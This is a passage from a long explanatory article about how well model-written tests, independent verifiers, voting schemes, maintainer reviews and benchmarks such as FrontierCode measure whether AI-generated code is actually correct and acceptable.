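Hiding the code from the test author prevents copying, and a second author may think of cases the first forgot. But two authors working separately from the same text can still misread it in the same way.

### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. OpenAI's o3 did much the same when it compared its contest programs with slower, simpler ones.

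Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

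Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student accounted for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher doesn't explain them.

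Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program, and that N-version programming might still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. In their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed the experiment, which examined only whether the versions failed independently.

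In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

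Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been about 0.3, so shared mistakes caused nearly all of the failures that remained.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, whereas Ron and colleagues trace many of theirs to hard or ambiguous parts of it. Both could be right, because the students could email questions about the specification, and everybody received the answer if a question revealed a general flaw. The agents had only the document and some examples.

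### What the standards require

Standards for critical software have long required somebody other than the developer to check it. Sion and April summarise two of them. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, the checkers should form their own understanding of the software, and the developers should not control the checkers' work or budget. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more checks, and more independence in carrying them out, when a failure would be more dangerous.

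Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to coding agents. Technical independence means the verifier must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may be a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's program must not start, configure or stop the verifier. In place of financial independence, they propose that the verifier have no stake in the builder's success. A verifier that earns a reward whenever the tests pass would not meet this condition.

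These rules deal with copying and pressure, which are real problems for agents, but they can't ensure that the verifier makes different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still forgot the same case.

### Ranking programs by agreement

CodeT uses agreement to choose among programs when there are no supplied tests. For each HumanEval problem, Chen and colleagues removed the examples from the description and had one model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is:

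score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

CodeT then submits a program from the group with the highest score. With OpenAI's strongest code model at the time, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs alone, as AlphaCode did, raised it only to 55.1%.

CodeT relies on wrong programs differing from one another, so that they seldom form large groups. Suppose a model writes 100 programs to find the median of a list. Forty sort the list first, 25 return the middle element without sorting, and the rest are wrong in various other ways. The model also writes 50 tests. Thirty use lists that are already in order, so both groups pass them. Twelve use unsorted lists and expect the correct median, and eight use unsorted lists and wrongly expect the middle element. The correct group passes 42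 tests and scores 40 × 42 = 1,680, while the unsorted group passes 38 and scores 25 × 38 = 950. CodeT therefore chooses a correct program even though eight of the tests are wrong.

If the model makes the mistake more often than not, the numbers reverse and CodeT selects the unsorted program. Generating more programs and tests doesn't help, because it only shows more precisely which reading the model produces most often. Agreement is therefore a sign of correctness when the model's most common reading is the right one and its mistakes differ from one another.

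Both cases occurred on HumanEval. On a problem that asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold, 61 programs were correct and 30 others wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold. The wrong programs passed more of the model's tests (226, compared with 218), but the larger, correct group won. On the problem about the first and last values, four programs that added up the whole list beat three correct ones.

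With one of the weaker models, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 of the 164 problems, even though the model had also written a correct program. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem description. CodeT also helped little on hard problems, where correct programs are rare. On AlphaCode's contest problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

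Ranking can still work when many tests are wrong, as with the search methods described earlier. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) reports that 60% to 73% of the tests its models wrote were correct, and argues that ranking works because correct tests outnumber wrong ones. Correct tests don't have to be the majority, though, because a wrong test that every program fails doesn't affect the ranking. The harmful tests, which Chen and colleagues call "toxic", are those that a wrong program passes and a correct one fails.

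### Do agents solve more tasks when they write tests?

Today's agents write tests for a single program as they work, but it's surprisingly hard to show that this helps. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

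The researchers then changed the instructions for four models. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so in nearly every task. It solved 359 of the 500, the same number as before, gaining 27 tasks and losing 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer when asked to write tests. The other two models were asked not to write test files. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks but read about half as much text, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer but read about a third less. Reading less text makes them cheaper to run.

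None of these differences is statistically significant, even if we combine the two models that stopped writing tests. Together they lost 113 tasks and gained 91, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in seven. The experiment could have missed a real benefit of a few percentage points from writing tests. It also didn't compare testing with no testing, since the agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it to a file.

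Many of the test files mostly printed values rather than testing the code. In the tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, they contained about 20 statements that printed a value and five that checked one. A printed value helps an agent understand the code, but the agent has to judge whether the value is right by comparing it with its own expectation.

A bad test can be worse than no test. Tao and colleagues had one agent write a test from the issue and a second agent revise its patch until the patch passed or the agent ran out of attempts. The second agent couldn't change the test, but it could submit a failing patch if it judged the test to be wrong. Using a small Qwen model, the second agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without a test. It solved 57.3% when the same model wrote the tests, and 65.3% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them.

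Only 22.2% of the Qwen model's attempts produced a test that failed on the original code, as it should, and passed on the developers' fix. Training raised this to 62.2%. When the second agent was also trained separately, the pair solved 72.6% of the problems. The trained second agent solved 68.3% without a test, so adding tests accounts for 4.3 of the 11.4 points gained, and some of those 4.3 points may come from the extra attempts.

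### What the tester needs to know

Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment suggests that what the tester knows matters more than the number of tests. One model wrote small functions, including a median, from short requests that didn't specify details such as how to handle invalid input. A second model then wrote tests, and the first repaired its code when it failed them. In one version the tester saw only the request, with advice to cover unusual cases, while in the other it also saw a list of detailed rules.

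The final code was correct 38 percentage points more often when the tester had the rules than when it didn't. Doubling the number of tests written without the rules barely helped. The tests written without the rules also rejected 33% of the programs that were already correct, while the tests based on the rules rejected none.

Testers who don't know a rule rarely test it, but how the rules were presented made little difference. In a follow-up with 30 faulty programs, testers who had the rules as an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of the faults, and those who had them as a checklist caught all 30. Testers who planned their tests carefully but didn't have the rules caught two. The tests mainly passed information to a model that hadn't received it, much like the answers that users give to TiCoder. The rules made no difference on problems where the difficulty lay in the algorithm.

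Even with a complete specification, models are worse at writing tests for an application than at writing the application itself. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked them to write a full set of tests for each. The researchers then ran the tests on an average of about 74 faulty copies of each application, with one requirement broken in each copy. They also asked the same agents to write the applications, and graded the results with a reference set of tests.

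| Model | Tests that accept the correct application | Planted faults caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

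Most of the tests were correct, so the main problem was missing cases. One application had a command that must accept several file paths, and a planted fault made it ignore the second path. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the fault because it tested the command with only one path, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two. Letting agents run the correct application while they wrote the tests didn't raise their scores, but increasing their reasoning effort did. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of the faults at its lowest effort setting and 46.5% at a much higher one.

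The planted faults were unusually hard to catch. The researchers had refined them to break as little else as possible, and 73% of them made only one of a typical application's several hundred reference tests fail. Ordinary bugs usually do more damage, so these tests would probably catch more than 55% of them.

Agents' tests can also skip the part of the program that matters. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) finds that coding agents are especially likely to add mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a system, such as a fake payment service that always approves the payment. The model writes the mock based on how it assumes the real service behaves. If that assumption is wrong, the code and the test contain the same mistake.

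*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes that agents had made to speed up software. Only 11% came with a test or benchmark of speed. When the researchers reran 30 of the changes that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The tests supplied with the changes could not have been used to distinguish the two groups.

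### The builder's tests against a second reader's

Sion and April compared a builder's own tests with those of a separate verifier on three small Python services, each with ten requirements, a few visible tests and a larger hidden set. They wrote one service themselves, for documents and payments. To avoid designing all the material around their own theory, they had two models with no other role in the study write the other two, for room bookings and equipment loans.

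The three services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each was a small change to the reference solution that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. In one, the key that prevents a repeated payment was tied to a login session instead of a user, so somebody who logged in again could pay twice.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the builder. It read the specification and visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. Another copy of the same model then acted as the verifier, with no access to the builder's conversation or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone. After the researchers locked those tests, it read the builder's program and added more. It also saw up to six altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, and could write tests to catch them. A third arrangement followed the same procedure with OpenAI's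 GPT-5.5 as the verifier.

The researchers ran everything five times per service. The table shows the average share of seeded faults that each set of tests caught, and the share of its tests that wrongly rejected the reference solution.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Bookings | Loans | All faults | Wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
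| Fresh copy, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Fresh copy, from the specification and the code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Fresh copy, both stages | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Sion and April registered their main comparison in advance. The two-stage verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder did, the builder detected one fault more often, and they tied on 34. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but it depends on the 12 faults that weren't ties, none of which were in the loans service. The repeated-payment fault was typical. The builder's program handled the key correctly, but the builder never wrote a test for it, so its tests wouldn't have detected a later change that broke it.

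The fresh copy may also have done better because it did more work. It used about 126,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per run on top of the builder's work, and it could learn from the altered programs. A fairer comparison would give the builder the same budget and altered programs, and ask it to improve its own tests.

The same objection applies to the result for GPT-5.5, which caught no more faults than the builder. GPT-5.5 used only about 70,000 tokens and may be a weaker tester than Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its result doesn't rule out that a model from another company has different blind spots and adds more than a copy of the builder would. With one model from each company, the study can't separate the effect of switching companies from differences in token use or testing ability.

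The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, passing both the visible and the hidden tests. The study therefore couldn't measure how often a verifier catches a builder's real mistakes, or how often the two misread the task in the same way. It shows only that a correct program can come with incomplete tests.

A verifier with few wrong tests can still block many correct programs, because one failed test is enough to reject one. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is. When Sion and April treated any failed test as a reason not to release the program, the two-stage verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs.

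Most of those blocks came from a fault in the researchers' own software. Programmers often write one test that runs on a list of inputs, but the software called every test without input, so these tests crashed on every program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as wrong. The builder first identified the fault when it received the failures as supposed bugs in its program. It replied that the tests had been called incorrectly and left its code alone.

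When the researchers reran the same tests properly, the main result became slightly stronger, with the verifier doing better on 11 faults and the builder on none. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 caught 200 of the 230 fault-and-run combinations, compared with 196 for the builder. The two-stage verifier still blocked correct programs in eight runs, so a person would have to review the disputed tests before using them to decide on a release.

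Reading the specification without the code also helped the fresh copy notice gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The fresh copy asked about the empty key in three of the five runs where it worked only from the specification, and in all five runs of the two-stage arrangement. The builder never asked. Such a question is more useful than a test, which would only have recorded the model's guess.

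### Model-written tests for training and grading

A model can write tests for other models' programs without supplying the expected answers. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make a set of tests called HardTests for 26,600 contest problems, for about 23 cents per problem. The model wrote some inputs directly and wrote programs to generate others. To find difficult cases, it also described several flawed solutions to each problem and wrote programs to generate inputs that would make those solutions fail.

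He et al. produced the expected answers by running up to eight human-written solutions on the inputs, and accepted the answers when two solutions agreed on more than 90% of them. If GPT-4o misread a problem, it could therefore produce a useless input, but usually not a wrong expected answer. The exception is the quarter of problems that accept several correct answers, for which GPT-4o also wrote the program that compares outputs.

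The researchers compared the results with verdicts from the contest sites' own tests. On the hardest problems, of the programs by a small Qwen model that passed TACO, an older set of tests, only 18% were correct. The figure was 56% with HardTests but 8% with only the inputs that GPT-4o had written directly, so the generator programs accounted for most of the improvement. They can produce inputs far larger than a model would write out, which exposes programs that are too slow.

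HardTests did less well on programs written by people. Of those that passed, 79% were correct, compared with 81% for TACO, although HardTests rejected far fewer correct programs. The HardTests paper found that 30% of the models' wrong programs ran out of time, compared with 15% of people's. The same tests can therefore catch one kind of author's mistakes better than another's, which supports the earlier worry that contest tests aimed at human mistakes may miss some that models make.

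Better tests also seemed to help in training. He and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same problems, using TACO's tests to reward one and HardTests to reward the other. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of 105 new problems at the first attempt. Afterward, the copy trained with TACO's tests solved 37.0% and the copy trained with HardTests solved 39.4%, a difference of only two or three problems. With ten attempts the gap was larger, 57.1% against 64.8%.

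*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) relied on a model more heavily, and people then checked the results. The benchmark has 110 tasks from games built with Unreal Engine 5, and each requires an agent to write a missing feature. A total of 1,114 hidden tests check the features, many by running the game. Claude Opus 4.8 helped write the tests. It also attempted the tasks, and GPT-5.5 reviewed its attempts for signs that a test required more than the specification did.

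Two experts in game development then compared 195 graded submissions with the specifications and upheld every verdict. They had reviewed 30 separately and at first disagreed about three, because the specification was ambiguous or the behaviour was hard to interpret. The 195 submissions came from only 39 tasks, and a faulty test is likely to affect several submissions to the same task. Finding no errors in 39 tasks is still compatible with an error rate of about 7% across tasks in general.

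The tests also detected 97.0% of 567 faults that La and colleagues had planted in correct solutions. They acknowledge that this figure is probably too high, because they had used the same faults to find and fix weak tests.

The benchmark also graded Claude Opus 4.8, which may have had an advantage if the tests it wrote reflected its own reading of the specifications. It solved at most 31.8% of the tasks, compared with 34.5% for GPT-5.5 and 46.4% for Claude Fable 5, so any advantage wasn't enough to put it ahead. A better check would be to have another model write tests for the same tasks and see whether the ranking changes.

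## Would a project's maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Maintainers read a patch as well as testing it. They may reject it because it is hard to read, changes files unnecessarily, or ignores the project's conventions. Tests of a program's behaviour can't detect these faults.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first attempt to measure the difference between passing tests and writing code that maintainers would accept. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, one per task, and judged that none could be accepted without changes.

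Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do what the task required. The staff estimated that a passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the average task. Four patches is a tiny sample, though. Even if half of all passing patches were acceptable, a sample of four would include no acceptable ones about 6% of the time.

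### What four maintainers decided

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, for which it recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving the main reason. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

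The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers accepted their patches on about 21%, or about 31% after dividing by 68%. With this adjustment, METR estimates an average gap of 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

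The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. On that assumption, about 55% of the passing AI patches were good enough. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches by mistake, the figure would be about 47%.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be large at either extreme, at about 18 or 30 points.

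Minor objections don't fully explain why maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests. Many of their objections to human work must have been minor, since they rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. But even when METR counted any passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were only about half their test scores.

### What the comparison leaves out

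The AI patches were first attempts, whereas programmers can usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. It expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and a round of feedback might do the same. The result does mean that a model that scores 60% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark can't necessarily finish 60% of a project's issues without help.

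The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that projects normally run on every proposed change, because these no longer worked on the old versions of the code that METR had restored. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing patches in the 2025 study.

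The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later models may do much better, so the figure of one half shouldn't be applied to them.

### Wrong patches and badly written ones

METR sorted patches into those that didn't fix the issue, those that broke other code, and those whose only serious fault was code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's standards. Only the first two groups are false passes, because patches in the third fix the issue without breaking other code.

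The mix of outcomes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in this respect.

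Earlier studies of SWE-bench Verified found that between 8% and 20% of passing patches were wrong. If that holds for METR's sample, wrong behaviour would explain less than half of the rejections that remain after adjustment, and most of the rest would be about quality. The comparison is rough because the models in METR's sample were mostly older and probably wrote more wrong patches.

### Had acceptance stopped improving?

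METR found that the rate at which maintainers accepted AI-generated code had risen more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but it called the evidence weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the difference was in the opposite direction.

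Some readers went further and concluded that acceptance hadn't improved at all since early 2025. Their argument was based on a standard check, in which a line is fitted to all the models but one and then used to predict the one left out. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with an average squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129.

This check can't show that progress had stopped. With 95 tasks per model, chance can move an adjusted acceptance rate by about six points in either direction, and four of the five models were released within about seven months. A flat line will therefore often predict best even if the true rate is rising by several points a year. Other readers objected that the sample mixed Anthropic's mid-range models with its most capable ones, and that it ended just before the release of models that many programmers found clearly better. The reasons for rejection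 also suggest some progress that the acceptance rate doesn't capture, since a working patch with poor style is closer to acceptable than one that fails the tests.

### One issue in 27

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one issue, or 3.7%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found faults, mostly unfair tests, in 59.4% of 138 tasks.

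The figures differ mainly because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 kept failing, whereas METR's failing patches came from ordinary runs, including runs by weaker models that often fail because their code is wrong. They also differ because OpenAI checked whether a task was faulty, while METR checked whether the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. A faulty task may not add to METR's figure, since a patch that fails an unfair test may also be one that a maintainer would reject.

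Both results can be right. OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The models METR tested failed about 44% of their tasks, so if they failed all the faulty ones, these would account for about 37% of the failures. If maintainers accepted patches for those tasks at the same rate as passing patches, also 37%, they would accept about 14% of all failing patches, or roughly four in 27. METR found one, and a result that low would happen by chance about one time in ten. The patches for faulty tasks may also have been worse than average, which would lower the expected number.

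### Writing the maintainers' standards down

Having maintainers read every patch is slow, and METR's baseline shows how much their decisions vary. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, which the company released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, along with the tests and grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

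Some criteria are "blockers", which means the maintainer would refuse a patch that fails any of them. They cover wrong behaviour and can also cover performance or changes outside the task's scope. The other criteria, such as readability, affect only an acceptable patch's score.

In the grading, ordinary tests check behaviour, and a program can check which files and how many lines the patch changed. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which rules out tests that would always pass. A language model judges criteria that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the code follows the project's usual design.

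Another model can adapt the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose. This would have helped with the Pylint task described earlier, where tests called a function by a name that did not appear in the issue. But the model could change a test so much that it no longer catches a real fault.

Before a task is accepted, its author tries to get a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. That figure comes from the company's own analysis, and the tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check it.

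These judgements can depend on small details. In one published task, the agent had to add a function called LOG_WARNING to a C++ project and use it for every warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with LOG_WARNING and sent the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text as with the maintainer's version, but the patch fails a blocker. If the project later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

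Lu and colleagues present this as a fault that doesn't affect behaviour. It arguably also violates the specification, which asked for "all warning logs" to go through the new function, since the later lines are part of the warning.

### How do current models score?

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives a patch a score of 0 if it fails any required criterion, called a "blocker". A patch that meets all the blockers scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the other criteria. The benchmark score is the average of these patch scores.

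This means the score isn't the share of patches that pass. A model that averages 45.5% must have met all the blockers in between 45.5% of its attempts (if it scored 100% on each of those) and 65% (if it scored 70% on each).

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October with 132 tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and each task has 43% more blockers. Many new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, an issue may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part, and the agent should fix both.

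| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

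The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores very sensitive to the number of blockers. A patch with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent blockers meets all ten only 60% of the time. So a low score may come from many nearly acceptable patches, and FrontierCode alone can't show how much work those patches would need.

The scores are also relevant to the dispute about progress. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of the original version. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the 100 tasks of version 1.1. Cognition revised the benchmark between the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a 20-point rise makes it unlikely that models had stopped improving by this kind of standard.

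### An outside check

Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, so independent runs are valuable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition, so it does not verify them independently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many companies, ran version 2.0 of the benchmark itself, three times per task. It measured 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, almost the same as Cognition's figures.

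The firm's scores and Cognition's agreed less in the lower half of the table. The firm got 28% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 1017, while Cognition got 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They may have tested different releases of the model, and the software around the model may also affect the score. A gap of about nine points is enough to reorder the models in that half of the table.

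OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the new model did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index of coding agents. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for a third of that index.

These runs show that Cognition reported the leading scores fairly, but not that the criteria are right, because Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's tasks, tests and criteria and changes only the model that judges patches against the written criteria. A better check of the criteria would be to ask other maintainers of the same projects, who hadn't seen the criteria, whether they would accept a sample of the patches.

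FrontierCode's standard may be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted. Cognition's audits often found unhandled cases in the accepted changes, and a security vulnerability in one of them. Stricter criteria are probably better for users, but they mean that a patch could fail FrontierCode and still get into the real project. Grading the originally accepted changes would provide a baseline like METR's.

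### Private code

Using code the public has never seen also makes a benchmark more like real work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from codebases the company licensed from other businesses. In one, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service and some collect no tax, while certain customers are exempt no matter which business they buy from. The agent has to work out how each of these arrangements works from the code and the connected services.

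Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. These scores are imprecise because there were only ten tasks, even though each model tried every task eight times. Real-SWE also uses an automatic grader, so it doesn't measure whether the companies' engineers would accept the code. But the results do suggest that working in an unfamiliar codebase is difficult for reasons beyond style. A company's own rules can determine what the program should do, so an agent that overlooks them can write code that produces wrong results, such as an incorrect tax charge.

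### Is a badly written fix still a fix?

Code quality can be treated as a separate standard from whether the code solves the problem. If somebody needs the median of one list, any program that returns it has solved the problem, however ugly the code. Similarly, a bug report describes something wrong with the software's behaviour, and a patch that corrects it has done what was asked. Projects also have different conventions, so one might accept a patch that another would reject, but that difference shouldn't affect whether the bug is fixed. In METR's baseline, maintainers turned down a third of the human changes that their projects had already accepted, which suggests that a rejection can depend on who reviews the patch.

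People who count quality as part of the problem can reply that a project's maintainers want a change they can keep, because they will have to read the code, fix it and build on it for years. In the terms Jackson and Zave used for the zoo turnstile, the requirement concerns the world outside the program, which here includes its maintainers. The LOG_WARNING patch works today but makes it easy for the next person who edits that function to introduce a bug. A patch that rewrites unrelated files may also behave correctly, but somebody has to check every line of it. If a programmer handed in such work, an employer would say the job wasn't finished.

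Looking at where a rule comes from resolves much of the disagreement. If a project's written guidelines require a certain format and the agent has received them, the format is part of the specification, and an agent that ignores it has failed the task. Fixing a bug everywhere it occurs is also part of the task, even if the issue mentions only one place, because it affects how the code behaves. But it would be unfair to say that an agent failed to solve the problem because it didn't guess a preference that a maintainer never stated, just as it was unfair to require "Sample" instead of "Sample.app" in the Vuls task.

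That leaves unwritten conventions that a careful reader could learn from the existing code. Whether to grade code on these depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To find out whether a model understood a bug, it makes sense to grade only the code's behaviour. To estimate how much work the model saves, an evaluation has to include the time a person spends cleaning up the code, which METR put at about a third of the time for the original job in 2025. A benchmark could report both figures, but a combined score like FrontierCode's makes it hard to recover either.

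Conventions such as documentation and tidy formatting may matter less when AI systems do the maintenance, because METR points out that these systems remember more than people and type faster. METR thinks this somewhat unlikely, since such conventions become more useful as a project grows. One could test it by having agents make a series of later changes, some on top of patches that maintainers accepted and some on top of working patches that they rejected for style, and comparing how often the changes go wrong.

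## Do general properties or proofs remove the dependence on who wrote the tests?

In most of the tests described so far, somebody chose an input and stored the expected answer. Property-based testing replaces the stored answers with a general rule and checks the program against it on many generated inputs. Mutation testing plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Formal verification proves that a program meets a precise specification for every valid input. These checks are harder to pass by luck than a handful of examples, but somebody still has to decide what the right behaviour is.

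### Rules instead of stored answers

To test a median function with properties, a tester writes a generator that produces, say, a thousand random lists, and a rule that the output for each list must satisfy. One such rule is the weak oracle described earlier, which requires the answer to be an element of the list. The program that doesn't sort and a program that returns the largest element both satisfy it. But the rule rejects programs that average the two middle numbers, since 1.5 is not an element of [1,2].

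A better rule is that reordering the list must not change the answer. The program that doesn't sort breaks this rule by giving 2 for [1,2,3] and 1 for [3,1,2], and the tester can see this without knowing the median of either list. But a program that returns the largest element passes. A much stronger rule is that at least half of the elements must be less than or equal to the answer, and at least half must be greater than or equal to it. For a list of odd length, only the median satisfies this rule. For [1,2], every number from 1 to 2 does, so a program can return the lower middle element, the upper one or their average and still pass.

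Even with a good rule, the test covers only the lists that the generator produces. The contrived program that is wrong only on [41,7,12] would almost certainly pass, because a generator that picks three whole numbers from 0 to 100 produces that list about once in a million tries.

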